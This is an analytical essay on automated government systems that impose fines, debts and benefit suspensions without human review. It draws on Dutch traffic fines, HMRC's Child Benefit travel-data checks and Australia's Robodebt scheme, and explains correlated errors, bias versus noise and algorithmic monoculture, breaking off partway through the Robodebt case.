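# Automated government classification systems that impose sanctions without human review: errors, oversight and audit

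## How government systems classify people and impose sanctions

Tax offices, benefits agencies and traffic authorities use computer systems to sort people into categories such as "overpaid", "uninsured" or "no longer resident", and then to stop a payment, raise a debt or send a fine. An automated decision is one that a computer system produces and puts into force, with legal or similarly serious effect on a person. Classification is the step that assigns the person to a category with consequences. A sanction is the burden that follows, such as a fine, a debt, a suspended payment or a seizure. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) uses a similar definition of automated decisions for Australian welfare law, including software that replaces an official's decision but not software that only aids one.

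Many automated decisions harm nobody, but problems arise when a system imposes a sanction and no official has looked at the case. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), a Dutch law-journal article, lists number-plate fines alongside benefit awards and tax assessments among the decisions that Dutch authorities take without direct human intervention.

### From a record to a sanction

In a case that reached the Dutch Supreme Court in 2016, a car owner was fined €130 because the car's mandatory inspection had expired. The vehicle authority, RDW, periodically compared its register of number plates with its records of inspection certificates, and a plate without a valid certificate led to a fine without a police officer stopping the car. The decision was formally attributed to an officer with the code 404040, who appeared to have found tens of thousands of violations, some of them at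 five to midnight on Christmas Eve. An appeal court objected that a fully automated process left no room for special circumstances. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2016), the lower house of parliament, that the Supreme Court had overruled the appeal court.

Most systems of this kind follow the same seven steps: data collection, matching to a person, classification, legal consequence, notice, enforcement and appeal. Errors can occur at any step.

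Agencies often reuse data collected for another purpose. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and in 2024 it began using Home Office travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), those records mainly hold what carriers report before departure, so a passenger who cancels at the last moment can still appear to have left. Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness, and HMRC's letter came two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*, a news report from Northern Ireland.

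The system then matches the record to a person. HMRC gave the Home Office each claimant's name, National Insurance number, date of birth and address. Traffic fines are matched by number plate, and Dutch law lets the authorities fine the registered keeper when they do not know who was driving. An error in the register therefore leads to repeated wrongful fines. *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), a ProDemos teaching case about the Dutch ombudsman, describes a woman known as Mrs M. who kept receiving fines because of false data in a vehicle registration. The agencies could waive each fine, but this did not stop new ones from being issued.

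A classification system applies a test it can compute, which may differ from the test in the law. Child Benefit generally requires a claimant to be "present and ordinarily resident" in the UK. The Home Office returned the names of people whose travel records showed an absence of 12 weeks or longer. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border was flagged as absent despite still meeting the legal requirement.

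The law may fix a sanction or leave the choice to the agency. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (De Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the Dutch traffic-fine act in its 35 years, describes a standard tariff that takes no account of personal circumstances when the authorities first impose a fine. HMRC had more discretion and chose to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Its notice told claimants of the suspension and asked for evidence of residence. For claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area, the notice ran to 14 pages and included more than 70 questions.

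Enforcement can also run with little human involvement. In the Netherlands, late payers of traffic fines face a surcharge of 50 percent and then another of 100 percent, which together triple the original amount. After that, the collection agency, CJIB, can take the money from a bank account or send a bailiff. CJIB reports in *Verkeersboetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026) that about 85 percent of people pay before any surcharge. In New South Wales, the state revenue office automated its garnishee orders, which take money directly from a debtor's bank account. The NSW Ombudsman's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* submission reports a finding of maladministration over how the office used these orders.

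The last stage is appeal. The recipient of a Dutch traffic fine has six weeks to appeal to the public prosecutor and need not pay in the meantime. A further appeal to a judge requires a deposit equal to the fine, according to *Achtergrondinformatie wet Mulder*, a guide from the Raad voor Rechtsbijstand, the Dutch legal aid board. De Wilde and Nauta found that people appealed just over 6 percent of the 2023 fines and that a third of those appeals led to annulment, or about 2 percent of all fines. The share of fines that were wrong could be higher, since many people will pay a modest fine rather than contest it, or lower if some fines were annulled on procedural grounds.

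### Rules, matches and learned models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance. For example, when a child turns 16, a UK Child Benefit claimant must confirm that the child is staying in education or training, and the payments stop automatically if no confirmation arrives. Anyone who has the rule and the facts can work out the result by hand.

Database matching joins two or more sets of records and flags discrepancies between them. The Dutch inspection fines and the Child Benefit travel checks both work this way. *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of an academic book on automation in government, treats matching as a form of rule-based system. That is strictly correct, but separating matching from other rule-based systems is useful in practice because a matching system can apply a good rule to the wrong pair of records.

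Learned statistical models infer their rules from historical records with known outcomes. The system finds patterns that go with those outcomes and uses them to give each new person a score. Somebody must choose the score above which the agency acts. *Technology and Public Law* gives the example of Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, an American tool for finding child-welfare cases with a high probability of serious injury or death. *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) describes an algorithm that the Argentine province of Salta worked on with Microsoft in 2018 to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers, from factors that included ethnicity and access to hot water. Neither tool issues a sanction by itself, but both classify people by probability, so even a model that works as intended will flag some people for something that never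 happens.

The best available count suggests that simpler kinds of system are the most common. In March 2024 the ombudsman of New South Wales published a list of 275 automated systems that the state's public bodies used or planned to use, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*. IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive* summarises the findings, which show that agencies were interested in AI but that simpler automation featured more. The count is incomplete because the research centre ADM+S, which did the work in 2023, relied partly on officials to report and describe their own systems, and only 35 of the state's 128 local councils answered. It also counted systems rather than decisions, and one traffic-fine system can make more decisions than a hundred pilot projects.

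### How much an official does

Any of these kinds of system can leave more or less of the decision to people. At one end of the range, an official decides with a computer's help. For example, the Dutch tax authority's road-use check, listed in the government's Algorithm Register as *Road use control (MRB)*, helps staff enforce vehicle taxes. A wrong output here wastes an official's time before it affects a taxpayer.

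Under the next arrangement the system proposes a sanction and an official reviews each output before it takes effect. Human review means that the official examines the individual case and has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Where the step exists on paper but nobody examines the case, as when an official approves a whole batch at once, it is nominal review. (The law has its own tests for how much involvement counts.)

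Child Benefit shows how hard it can be to tell automated decisions from human ones. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension by hand. But HMRC had removed the main check from the start of the process because it judged it too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. That check involved searching payroll records for signs of continuing work in the UK. In the busiest week, those staff opened 5,240 enquiries. When HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, it reinstated 5,327 payments, 22 percent of all the cases. If checking payroll records at the start would have prevented more than a fifth of the suspensions, the manual step was close to nominal.

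In another group of systems, an official becomes involved only after the person complains. RDW's check for uninsured vehicles, which picked out about 250,000 apparent offenders in 2014 according to a paper before the Tweede Kamer, partly avoided this by first sending the keeper a letter. The keeper could reply to show that the vehicle was insured, and an official dealt with the replies. Keepers who did not reply were fined automatically. No such letter preceded the inspection fines, so keepers could explain themselves only after being fined.

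In systems where officials review a case only after a complaint, nobody reviews the cases of people who stay silent. Moynihan's *Robodebt* recounts that Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by computer, treated a missing reply as acceptance of the debt. People fail to answer official letters for many reasons, including having moved house.

### Naming the errors

Suppose a benefits agency pays 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 10,000, or 1 percent, break a rule and 990,000 do not. That rate is realistic. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants against flight records, and HMRC eventually confirmed that 2,245 of them, or 1.1 percent, were ineligible. The pilot also provides real values for most of the terms needed to describe a system's errors.

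| Term | Meaning | Child Benefit pilot, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A person classified as a violator who is not one | 1,938 people |
| False negative | A violator whom the system misses | Unknown |
| False-positive rate | False positives as a share of everyone who kept the rule | About 1% |
| Precision | Real violators as a share of everyone classified as a violator | 54% |

The counts come from the National Audit Office, and the false-positive rate is calculated from them, assuming that nearly everyone outside the matches was eligible. That rate is a percentage of almost 200,000 people, most of whom never came to HMRC's attention, while precision is a percentage of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated. An agency can truthfully quote either figure, but readers would form very different impressions from each. In the pilot, the payroll check removed 527 of the false positives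 before anyone lost a payment, which raised precision to 61 percent among the people whose payments were suspended.

The number of false negatives is unknown because HMRC investigated only the matches. The data covered only flights, so it would have missed a claimant who left permanently by ferry. The precision figure is also less reliable than it appears, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled.

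The share of claimants found ineligible also depends on when it is counted. The wider rollout of August to October 2025 covered about 23,800 claimants. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave Parliament a monthly table showing that the share of closed cases found ineligible was 8 percent in December, 41 percent in February and 39 percent by late July. The share rose because most entitled people proved their eligibility early, then dipped as some claimants won a reconsideration. On the July figures, HMRC had suspended payments to around 14,400 people who were entitled to them all along.

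### The case for automation, and its limit

The most obvious reason to automate is volume. The Dutch authorities imposed nearly eight million traffic fines in 2024. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 1.3 million hours. Before 1990, minor traffic offences went through the criminal courts, where many offenders ignored the first demand and set off a slow prosecution. Today the state eventually collects 93 percent of the fines, according to De Wilde and Nauta. Automation also saves time and money, and *Technology and Public Law*, a generally critical text, acknowledges that software may treat like cases alike more reliably than tired people do.

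Automation can also find things that officials would miss. HMRC might receive a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family for 16 years. Based on the pilot, HMRC expected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, while the UK government usually asks for at least £3 from such work. HMRC had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year, but it puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, after handling more than 22,500 phone calls from claimants. Marks also expects the longer-term total to fall short of the original estimate.

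Claimants can also benefit from automation. Moynihan, a sharp critic of Robodebt, points to automatic renewals in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The state uses data it already holds, so recipients don't have to fill in a form. HMRC made a related argument for its travel checks, saying the alternative was to ask all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. The benefit goes to 6.9 million families.

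The Medicaid example involves granting a benefit, where mistakes are easier to bear. A wrongful grant costs the government a little money, and the agency can look for the error later, though the recipient may then face a demand for repayment. A wrongful sanction immediately affects a household that may have no savings and has to prove its innocence to an agency that can withhold its income in the meantime. Moynihan concludes that an automatic decision to impose a loss should trigger a second review. To its credit, HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but backdated money arrives too late to pay the rent when it is due.

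The safeguards in the Dutch traffic-fine act were designed for smaller fines than it now imposes. According to *De wet Mulder is ontspoord en verdient een sociale herziening*, a law-journal article, the legislators who wrote the act thought that fully automatic punishment without a judge was defensible only if the penalty stayed so light that paying it could hardly be a hardship. De Wilde and Nauta calculate that the tariffs have since risen by more than 220 percent from their 1994 level, while consumer prices have risen by about 70 percent.

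Stronger safeguards need not cost much. From March 2026, HMRC gave claimants at least a month to respond before it suspended payments. At the current rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, a month of wrong payments costs about £117. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout for an extra month would have cost roughly £1.1 million, assuming one child each, compared with the £60 million that HMRC says it protected.

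## How a system's error differs from an official's error

Thousands of the mistaken Child Benefit suspensions happened because HMRC had dropped the payroll check for every claimant at once. Errors are correlated when they occur together from a shared cause, such as one faulty rule or data source. By contrast, an official who misreads a file normally harms one person.

The case for treating automated sanctions differently rests on this contrast. It has four steps:

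1. One rule decides every case.
2. Where the rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone in the same position, so its errors are correlated.
3. Correlated errors fall on the same people each time the program runs, build up quickly, and survive a repeat check by the same program.
4. Safeguards designed for the scattered mistakes of officials will therefore miss much of the harm, and automated systems need different ones.

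### Where correlated errors come from

Errors are correlated only when they share a cause, which may affect many people in the same month or one person month after month. Using one rule is not enough to make them correlated. If the rule is correct but clerks sometimes mistype a date of birth, the mistakes will be scattered across the population, much like those of tired officials.

| Cause of the error | Affects many people together? | Affects the same person again? |
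|---|---|---|
| An official's slip | No | Rarely |
| A false entry in one person's record | No | Yes |
| One month's data arriving incomplete | Yes | No |
| A wrong rule | Yes | Yes |

Mrs M. kept receiving Dutch traffic fines because of false registration data, which is the problem in the second row. Australia's Robodebt debts were calculated by income averaging, which belongs in the last row.

A learned model can contain a wrong rule that nobody wrote. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) describes a program that appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but was detecting the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. The word was linked to pneumonia because patients with the disease were more likely to have come by ambulance. The program's apparent success did not carry over to other hospitals.

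Separate programs can also share errors if they share data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker by the share expected by chance. For example, if two agencies each wrongly sanction 5 percent of people, 0.25 percent would suffer both errors by chance. If both agencies wrongly sanction the same people, 5 percent suffer both errors and the ratio is 20.

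In the paper's experiments on three standard datasets, sharing training data reliably raised the score. Results were mixed when programs shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The experiments used benchmark data, so they don't show how large the effect is in government. But two agencies that both relied on the Home Office's travel records would share a source of error.

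### How correlation changes the total

Suppose an agency decides N cases in one round, and each has the same probability p of being wrong. Count a wrong decision as 1 and a correct one as 0, so that the sum is the number of errors. Each case contributes a variance of p(1 − p). If any two cases have a correlation of r, each ordered pair also contributes r × p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Adding these together gives:

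**Variance of total errors = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]**

If each of 100,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of error, the expected number of errors is 5,000 however correlated the errors are, but the spread around that number depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between cases (r) | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 69 | 100,000 |
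| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 229 | about 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 2,180 | about 100 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 21,794 | 1 |

If errors are independent and occur in 5% of cases, about 19 in 20 rounds of 100,000 cases will produce between 4,860 and 5,140 errors, so an agency can plan its phone lines and appeals staff. If the errors in each pair of cases have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is more than 30 times as large. Nobody could notice a correlation this weak by comparing two files, but it accounts for most of the variation in the total because 100,000 cases contain about five billion pairs.

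A correlation of 0.01 could arise from an occasional bad data delivery. Suppose the error rate is about 4.3 percent in nine rounds out of ten, and an incomplete file raises it to about 11.5 percent in the tenth. The average is still 5 percent, but the bad round produces about 11,500 wrong decisions instead of 4,300. An agency that tested the system only in good rounds would underestimate its error rate.

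When errors are correlated, a larger caseload does not remove the variation in the error rate. If errors are independent, going from 100,000 cases to a million cuts the standard deviation of the error rate from 0.07 to 0.02 percentage points. If the correlation between errors is 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 2.2 points.

### The same people, month after month

The formula covers a single round, so it does not show how errors are distributed among people when a system runs repeatedly. Suppose the agency checks the same 100,000 people every month for a year and gets 5 percent of the decisions wrong each time. The errors could be independent from month to month, or a fixed rule could give the wrong result for the same 5,000 people every time.

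| Times wronged in a year | Independent errors | Fixed faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54,036 people | 95,000 people |
| Once | 34,128 people | 0 |
| Twice | 9,879 people | 0 |
| 3 to 11 times | 1,957 people | 0 |
| 12 times | 0 | 5,000 people |

The first row comes from 0.95 to the twelfth power, which is about 0.54. Both versions produce 60,000 wrong decisions in the year and have the same monthly error rate, so an agency that reported only that rate could not tell them apart.

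The faulty rule has the advantage of wronging far fewer people, but it does more harm overall if each further month of lost payments does more damage than the last, as seems likely for people without savings. A family that wrongly loses one month of Child Benefit for a first child is about £117 short and may be able to borrow it, while a family that loses every payment for a year is about £1,400 short and may by then have lost faith in the appeals process.

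Running the same program again on the same data does not correct its errors. Suppose the program wrongly sanctioned 5,000 people. If an official who is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the program, re-examined those cases, about 250 wrongful sanctions would remain. If the agency ran the program again instead, all 5,000 would remain, and the agency might be more confident in the results because it had run every case twice.

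### Bias and noise

Human officials disagree with each other, a weakness that programs mostly lack. This unwanted variation between decisions on like cases is called noise, while bias is error in a consistent direction. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias with a team of friends who share a rifle at a shooting range. Their shots land close together but away from the target, so an observer can predict where the next one will land, whereas a noisy team's shots scatter.

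For numerical judgments, the two combine in a simple equation that Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, discusses with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

**Mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Suppose someone owes an agency £1,000. Five officials assess the debt at £700, £900, £1,000, £1,100 and £1,300. Their average is right, so they have no bias. Their mean squared error, which is the average of the squares of their errors, is 40,000, and their noise is the square root of that, £200. A program assesses the same debt at £1,200 every time. It has no noise and a bias of £200, so its mean squared error is also 40,000.

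By this measure the officials and the program are equally inaccurate, but the consequences differ. Across 1,000 similar debts, the program overcharges people by £200,000 in total, while the officials' overcharges and undercharges roughly cancel out. This cancelling helps the public accounts but not the person assessed at £1,300. The equation also treats an overcharge and an undercharge of the same size as equally bad, which they are not for someone on a low income.

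Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to many staff who do the same job and measures how far their answers differ. When he and his colleagues tried this with insurance underwriters, executives had expected the answers to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by about 55 percent.

*Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, analysed American asylum decisions, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 percent.

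TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an analysis of court records, explains that when a court assigns cases at random, each judge with a large enough caseload gets an equivalent mix of applicants. Large differences in these judges' grant rates are therefore unlikely to arise because the stricter judges had weaker cases.

The asylum figures show how inconsistent officials can be, but they are not a fair estimate of inconsistency in the simple decisions that governments automate most easily. Officials deciding asylum claims must judge whether an applicant is telling the truth, and they are much more likely to disagree about that than about whether a car had a valid inspection certificate in March.

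A noise audit is a cheap and practical way to test people because it does not require anyone to know the correct answer. It will not reveal a program's errors, however, because the program will give the same answer every time an agency submits the same case, even if that answer is wrong. To find those errors, somebody has to establish the correct decisions and compare the program's decisions with them.

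### When arbitrary decisions repeat

Creel and Hellman, a philosopher and a law professor, ask what is wrong with an arbitrary decision. They mainly consider hiring and lending. An employer who rejects everyone without purple shoelaces is behaving foolishly, but in their view a single foolish rejection does not wrong the applicant, who has no right to an employer that pursues its own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of race does wrong them, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.)

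"The Algorithmic Leviathan" argues that arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. An applicant rejected by one employer for an irrelevant trait is then rejected by the others too. The moral objection is that the applicant is shut out of a large and important area of life without adequate justification. This objection applies even if the algorithm passes the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups, because those tests can miss an individual whom the algorithm repeatedly misjudges.

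The first half of their argument does not carry over well to government sanctions. They say criminal justice is different because the interests at stake create duties of accuracy. A fine or a debt demand is closer to criminal justice than to a job application, so even a single arbitrary sanction wrongs the person who receives it. The second half may apply more strongly to government than to employers, because a rejected applicant can look for a firm that uses other software, while a taxpayer cannot switch to another national tax authority.

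In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the claim about exclusion. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing may change which ten. They concede that if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, an applicant has more chances of success when the algorithms differ. They regard such thresholds as unrealistic for hiring, because using different algorithms would then create more jobs.

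Sanctions usually work by threshold. HMRC had no fixed number of suspensions to make and could have suspended 5,000 payments or 25,000. The main reply to Creel and Hellman is therefore much weaker here. But an applicant rejected nine times needs only one job offer, whereas nine correct decisions do not undo one wrongful sanction. Varying the errors would leave fewer people wronged every time but more people wronged at least once, as in the twelve-month example.

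Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random between equally accurate algorithms for each decision, so that the same person is not excluded everywhere. In their example, a job has 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One algorithm wrongly rejects only Juan, and another wrongly rejects only Alice. Random selection requires different models that are equally good, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce them without deliberate effort. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recommends that developers who have no good reason for a design choice prefer an arbitrary option to the conventional one, so that different systems do not all fail in the same way.

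For sanctions, the randomising remedy would mean choosing at random each month which innocent people to fine. It also wouldn't work for a fixed-rule system, because the law sets one test and the agency has no authority to rotate through alternatives. A more promising idea, mentioned briefly in the same paper, is to have people re-examine a random subset of the decisions by a different method. This adds an independent judgment without making anyone's sanction depend on chance.

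### When everyone uses the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall when everyone uses it, even if nothing unusual goes wrong.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The two human evaluators make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking and its mistakes.

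The theorem requires two conditions:

- **An independent opinion is valuable.** When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list.
- **A weaker competitor is helpful.** The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under certain conditions, however accurate two firms' human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use regardless of what the other does. Yet the firms would hire better people in total if both kept their human evaluators.

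The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator, because choosing second from a separate ranking is better than taking the second name on the ranking its competitor chose from. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the other firm does better by using it too. At some accuracy in between, that firm is indifferent, but it is already worse off than if both firms used human evaluators, because its competitor now takes better candidates. The same is true with the firms reversed. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms have a reason to use it, even though their combined result is still worse than with human evaluators.

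The effect can be small. In one example with three candidates, the shared algorithm reduced the total quality of hires by about 4 percent. In another with three firms, each firm's result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under one standard mathematical model of ranking, and in a case with 15 candidates, the firm choosing second did better by sharing the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

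The theorem does not apply directly to automated sanctions because firms in the model compete for a limited supply of good candidates, while a benefits agency does not compete for claimants. It therefore does not prove that governments should avoid using one program for everyone.

The first condition, about the value of independence, does carry over. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee that ranks candidates and hires the best one. To make a second hire, it can take the next name on the list or meet again the next day and draw up a new ranking. If the condition holds, the committee should meet again, even though it will judge no better the next day, because the new ranking will contain different mistakes. An agency reviewing a sanction has a similar reason to want a second opinion that does not depend on the first.

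A second system bought from a different company may repeat the first system's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many language models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

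*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Some of those questions may have leaked into the training data, which would distort the figures. Neither study tested decisions about benefits or fines, and the models in the second are no longer the newest. Still, an agency that wants to use one model to check another should measure how often both fail on the same cases before relying on the check.

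### Officials share causes too

The standard deviation of 69 assumed that every error was independent, which is not true in any real office. Each official is in a sense a small system with its own rule, so if the Miami judge who granted 5 percent of Colombian claims was too strict, that judge's mistakes were correlated with each other.

Correlation within each official's caseload has a limited effect on the total number of errors if officials err independently of each other. Suppose 200 officials decide 500 cases each, again with a 5 percent error rate, and the correlation within each caseload is 0.1, ten times that in the earlier example of a program. The standard deviation of the total is about 490, less than a quarter of the program's 2,180, because lenient and careful officials partly offset strict and careless ones.

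But officials often don't decide independently of each other. They attend the same training, follow the same manual and may have to meet the same target for cases closed or money recovered. HMRC's temporary staff made thousands of similar mistakes by hand because they all followed the same process. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials applied one harsh reading of the law to thousands of families. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that their concern extends beyond algorithms to any decision-makers who rely on highly correlated evaluations.

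This objection shows that the contrast between people and machines is too simple. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that governments should compare digital algorithms with the "human algorithms" they would replace, and ask which works better. The risk of correlated error depends on how many decisions rely on the same unchecked assumption, so an instruction to staff can be as dangerous as a line of code.

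Shared pressures do not usually make people behave identically. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on American employers in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An official following a bad instruction may also notice that ten claimants in a row have sent in the same payslips, and tell a manager. Whether officials do so when a computer has already given an answer is a separate problem. Staff also work more slowly than a program, which could process 100,000 cases overnight.

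### Is inconsistency any fairer?

A defender of automation can reply that human inconsistency is itself unjust, because an asylum seeker's safety should not depend on which judge happens to hear the case. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise in government agencies, and that to that extent they reduce errors and prevent unequal treatment. He accepts that algorithms can also perpetuate discrimination, for example if they learn from discriminatory past decisions.

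Scattered errors are therefore harmful too. The 45,964 people wronged at least once under independent errors have as good a complaint about each wrongful sanction as the 5,000 people under the faulty rule. It also wouldn't make sense to reintroduce human inconsistency just to spread mistakes across more people.

Consistency is valuable only if the decision is worth repeating. Creel and Hellman point out that if a tool misjudges one person, the principle of treating like cases alike requires it to misjudge the next similar person too. A program that wrongly stops the benefits of everyone who flies out of Belfast and returns by land treats those travellers alike, but it treats them worse than other residents who meet the same legal test. Sunstein's argument gives governments a good reason to replace erratic decisions with a correct rule, but it does not reduce the need to check whether the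 rule is correct.

### Faults that can be fixed everywhere

Correlated errors also have an advantage, because one correction can fix them all. Human inconsistency is much harder to remove. After an internal review confirmed large disparities between immigration judges, the American immigration courts introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, the disparities had fallen somewhat by 2009 but risen markedly by 2016, as the backlog grew and the courts focused on speed.

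American sentencing guidelines from 1984 limited how much judges could vary their sentences for the same crime. After the guidelines became advisory in 2005, Kahneman told Nesterak, that variation returned to roughly its previous level and the judges were happier. A corrected program does not return to its old error in this way, though a later update can introduce a new error for everyone just as quickly as the fix removed the old one.

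A fault in one program may also be easier to trace than errors made by many officials. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, since the outcomes depend directly on its rankings instead of on many different decision-makers. If an agency has kept its data and the version of the program it used, it can search for everyone the fault affected, whereas no such search can find all the cases that tired officials misread.

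These are strong arguments, but they depend on somebody discovering the fault, and an error applied consistently is easy to mistake for intended policy. In the twelve-month example, an agency that finds the faulty rule after one month has 5,000 wrongful sanctions to reverse, while one that takes a year has 60,000. The agency can use its records to repay people, but repayment does not restore a home that someone lost in the meantime.

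Appeals alone can be a slow way to discover a system's error. About 6 percent of people appeal a Dutch traffic fine. If the 5,000 people wronged in one month appealed at that rate and every appeal succeeded, 300 would get their money back and 4,700 would not. The agency might take the low number of appeals as evidence that the system was working. But those 300 appeals would all concern the same problem, so an agency that compared them could find the fault and help everyone else.

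### What remains of the argument

The first step of the argument is sound for most of the systems it concerns. The second needs a qualification, because one rule produces correlated errors only when the fault lies in the rule or in data that many cases share. Random mistakes in individual records do not accumulate in this way, even if one affects the same person for years.

The claim about repeat checks is the most certain of the three in the third step, because it follows from logic alone that a program applying the same rule to the same data will reach the same result. Whether errors recur for the same people depends on whether their circumstances and records stay the same. How quickly errors build up depends on how many cases the program decides before someone checks its results against the facts.

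The conclusion also holds, but it applies to more than computers. Any process that makes thousands of decisions on one unchecked assumption, including one in which officials follow a manual, needs a safeguard beyond the review of individual cases. At a minimum, the agency should check some decisions against evidence that the original process did not use. When an appeal reveals a fault in the rule or the shared data, the agency should search for everyone else in the same position, including those who never complained.

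## Three cases of mass wrongful accusation: Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

During the 2010s, authorities in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands accused thousands of people of taking money they were not entitled to, and many of the accusations were false. In each place the authority applied one unchecked assumption to case after case, but the amount of automation differed a great deal. Australia's system calculated debts and sent out the notices, Michigan's system issued findings of fraud, and in the Netherlands officials assessed the claims themselves. Comparing the three cases therefore gives some idea of how much of the harm came from automation.

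### Australia: how income averaging invents a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office holds a different figure, which is the total that employers paid each person over the year. Robodebt, which the Department of Human Services began in July 2015, compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the process:

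1. Take the person's annual pay from the tax office.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they do not prove it, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, which they report correctly. Their annual pay is A$26,000, and averaging assigns A$1,000 of it to every fortnight. In this simplified example, people on benefit can earn A$150 a fortnight before they lose anything (the free area), and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the taper). The system would calculate:

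**(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 overpaid per fortnight**

**A$425 × 13 fortnights = A$5,525 owed**

This person owes nothing. A second person who earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, but reported no earnings during the 13 on benefit, would owe A$5,525. Both earned A$26,000 over the year, so nobody can tell from the tax figure alone which of them owes money.

Before Robodebt, officials rarely used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Robodebt made averaging the default for anyone who did not supply better evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

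### Removing the officials

For the first year, staff worked through the cases by hand. The online version, in which recipients were supposed to correct their own records, went live in July 2016. Under an earlier matching program, officials had investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies a year. By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal journal LSJ.

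AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's finding that no official meaningfully took part in calculating those debts or notifying people of them. Debts based on wrong data, or on good data that the system applied wrongly, went out without review. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did".

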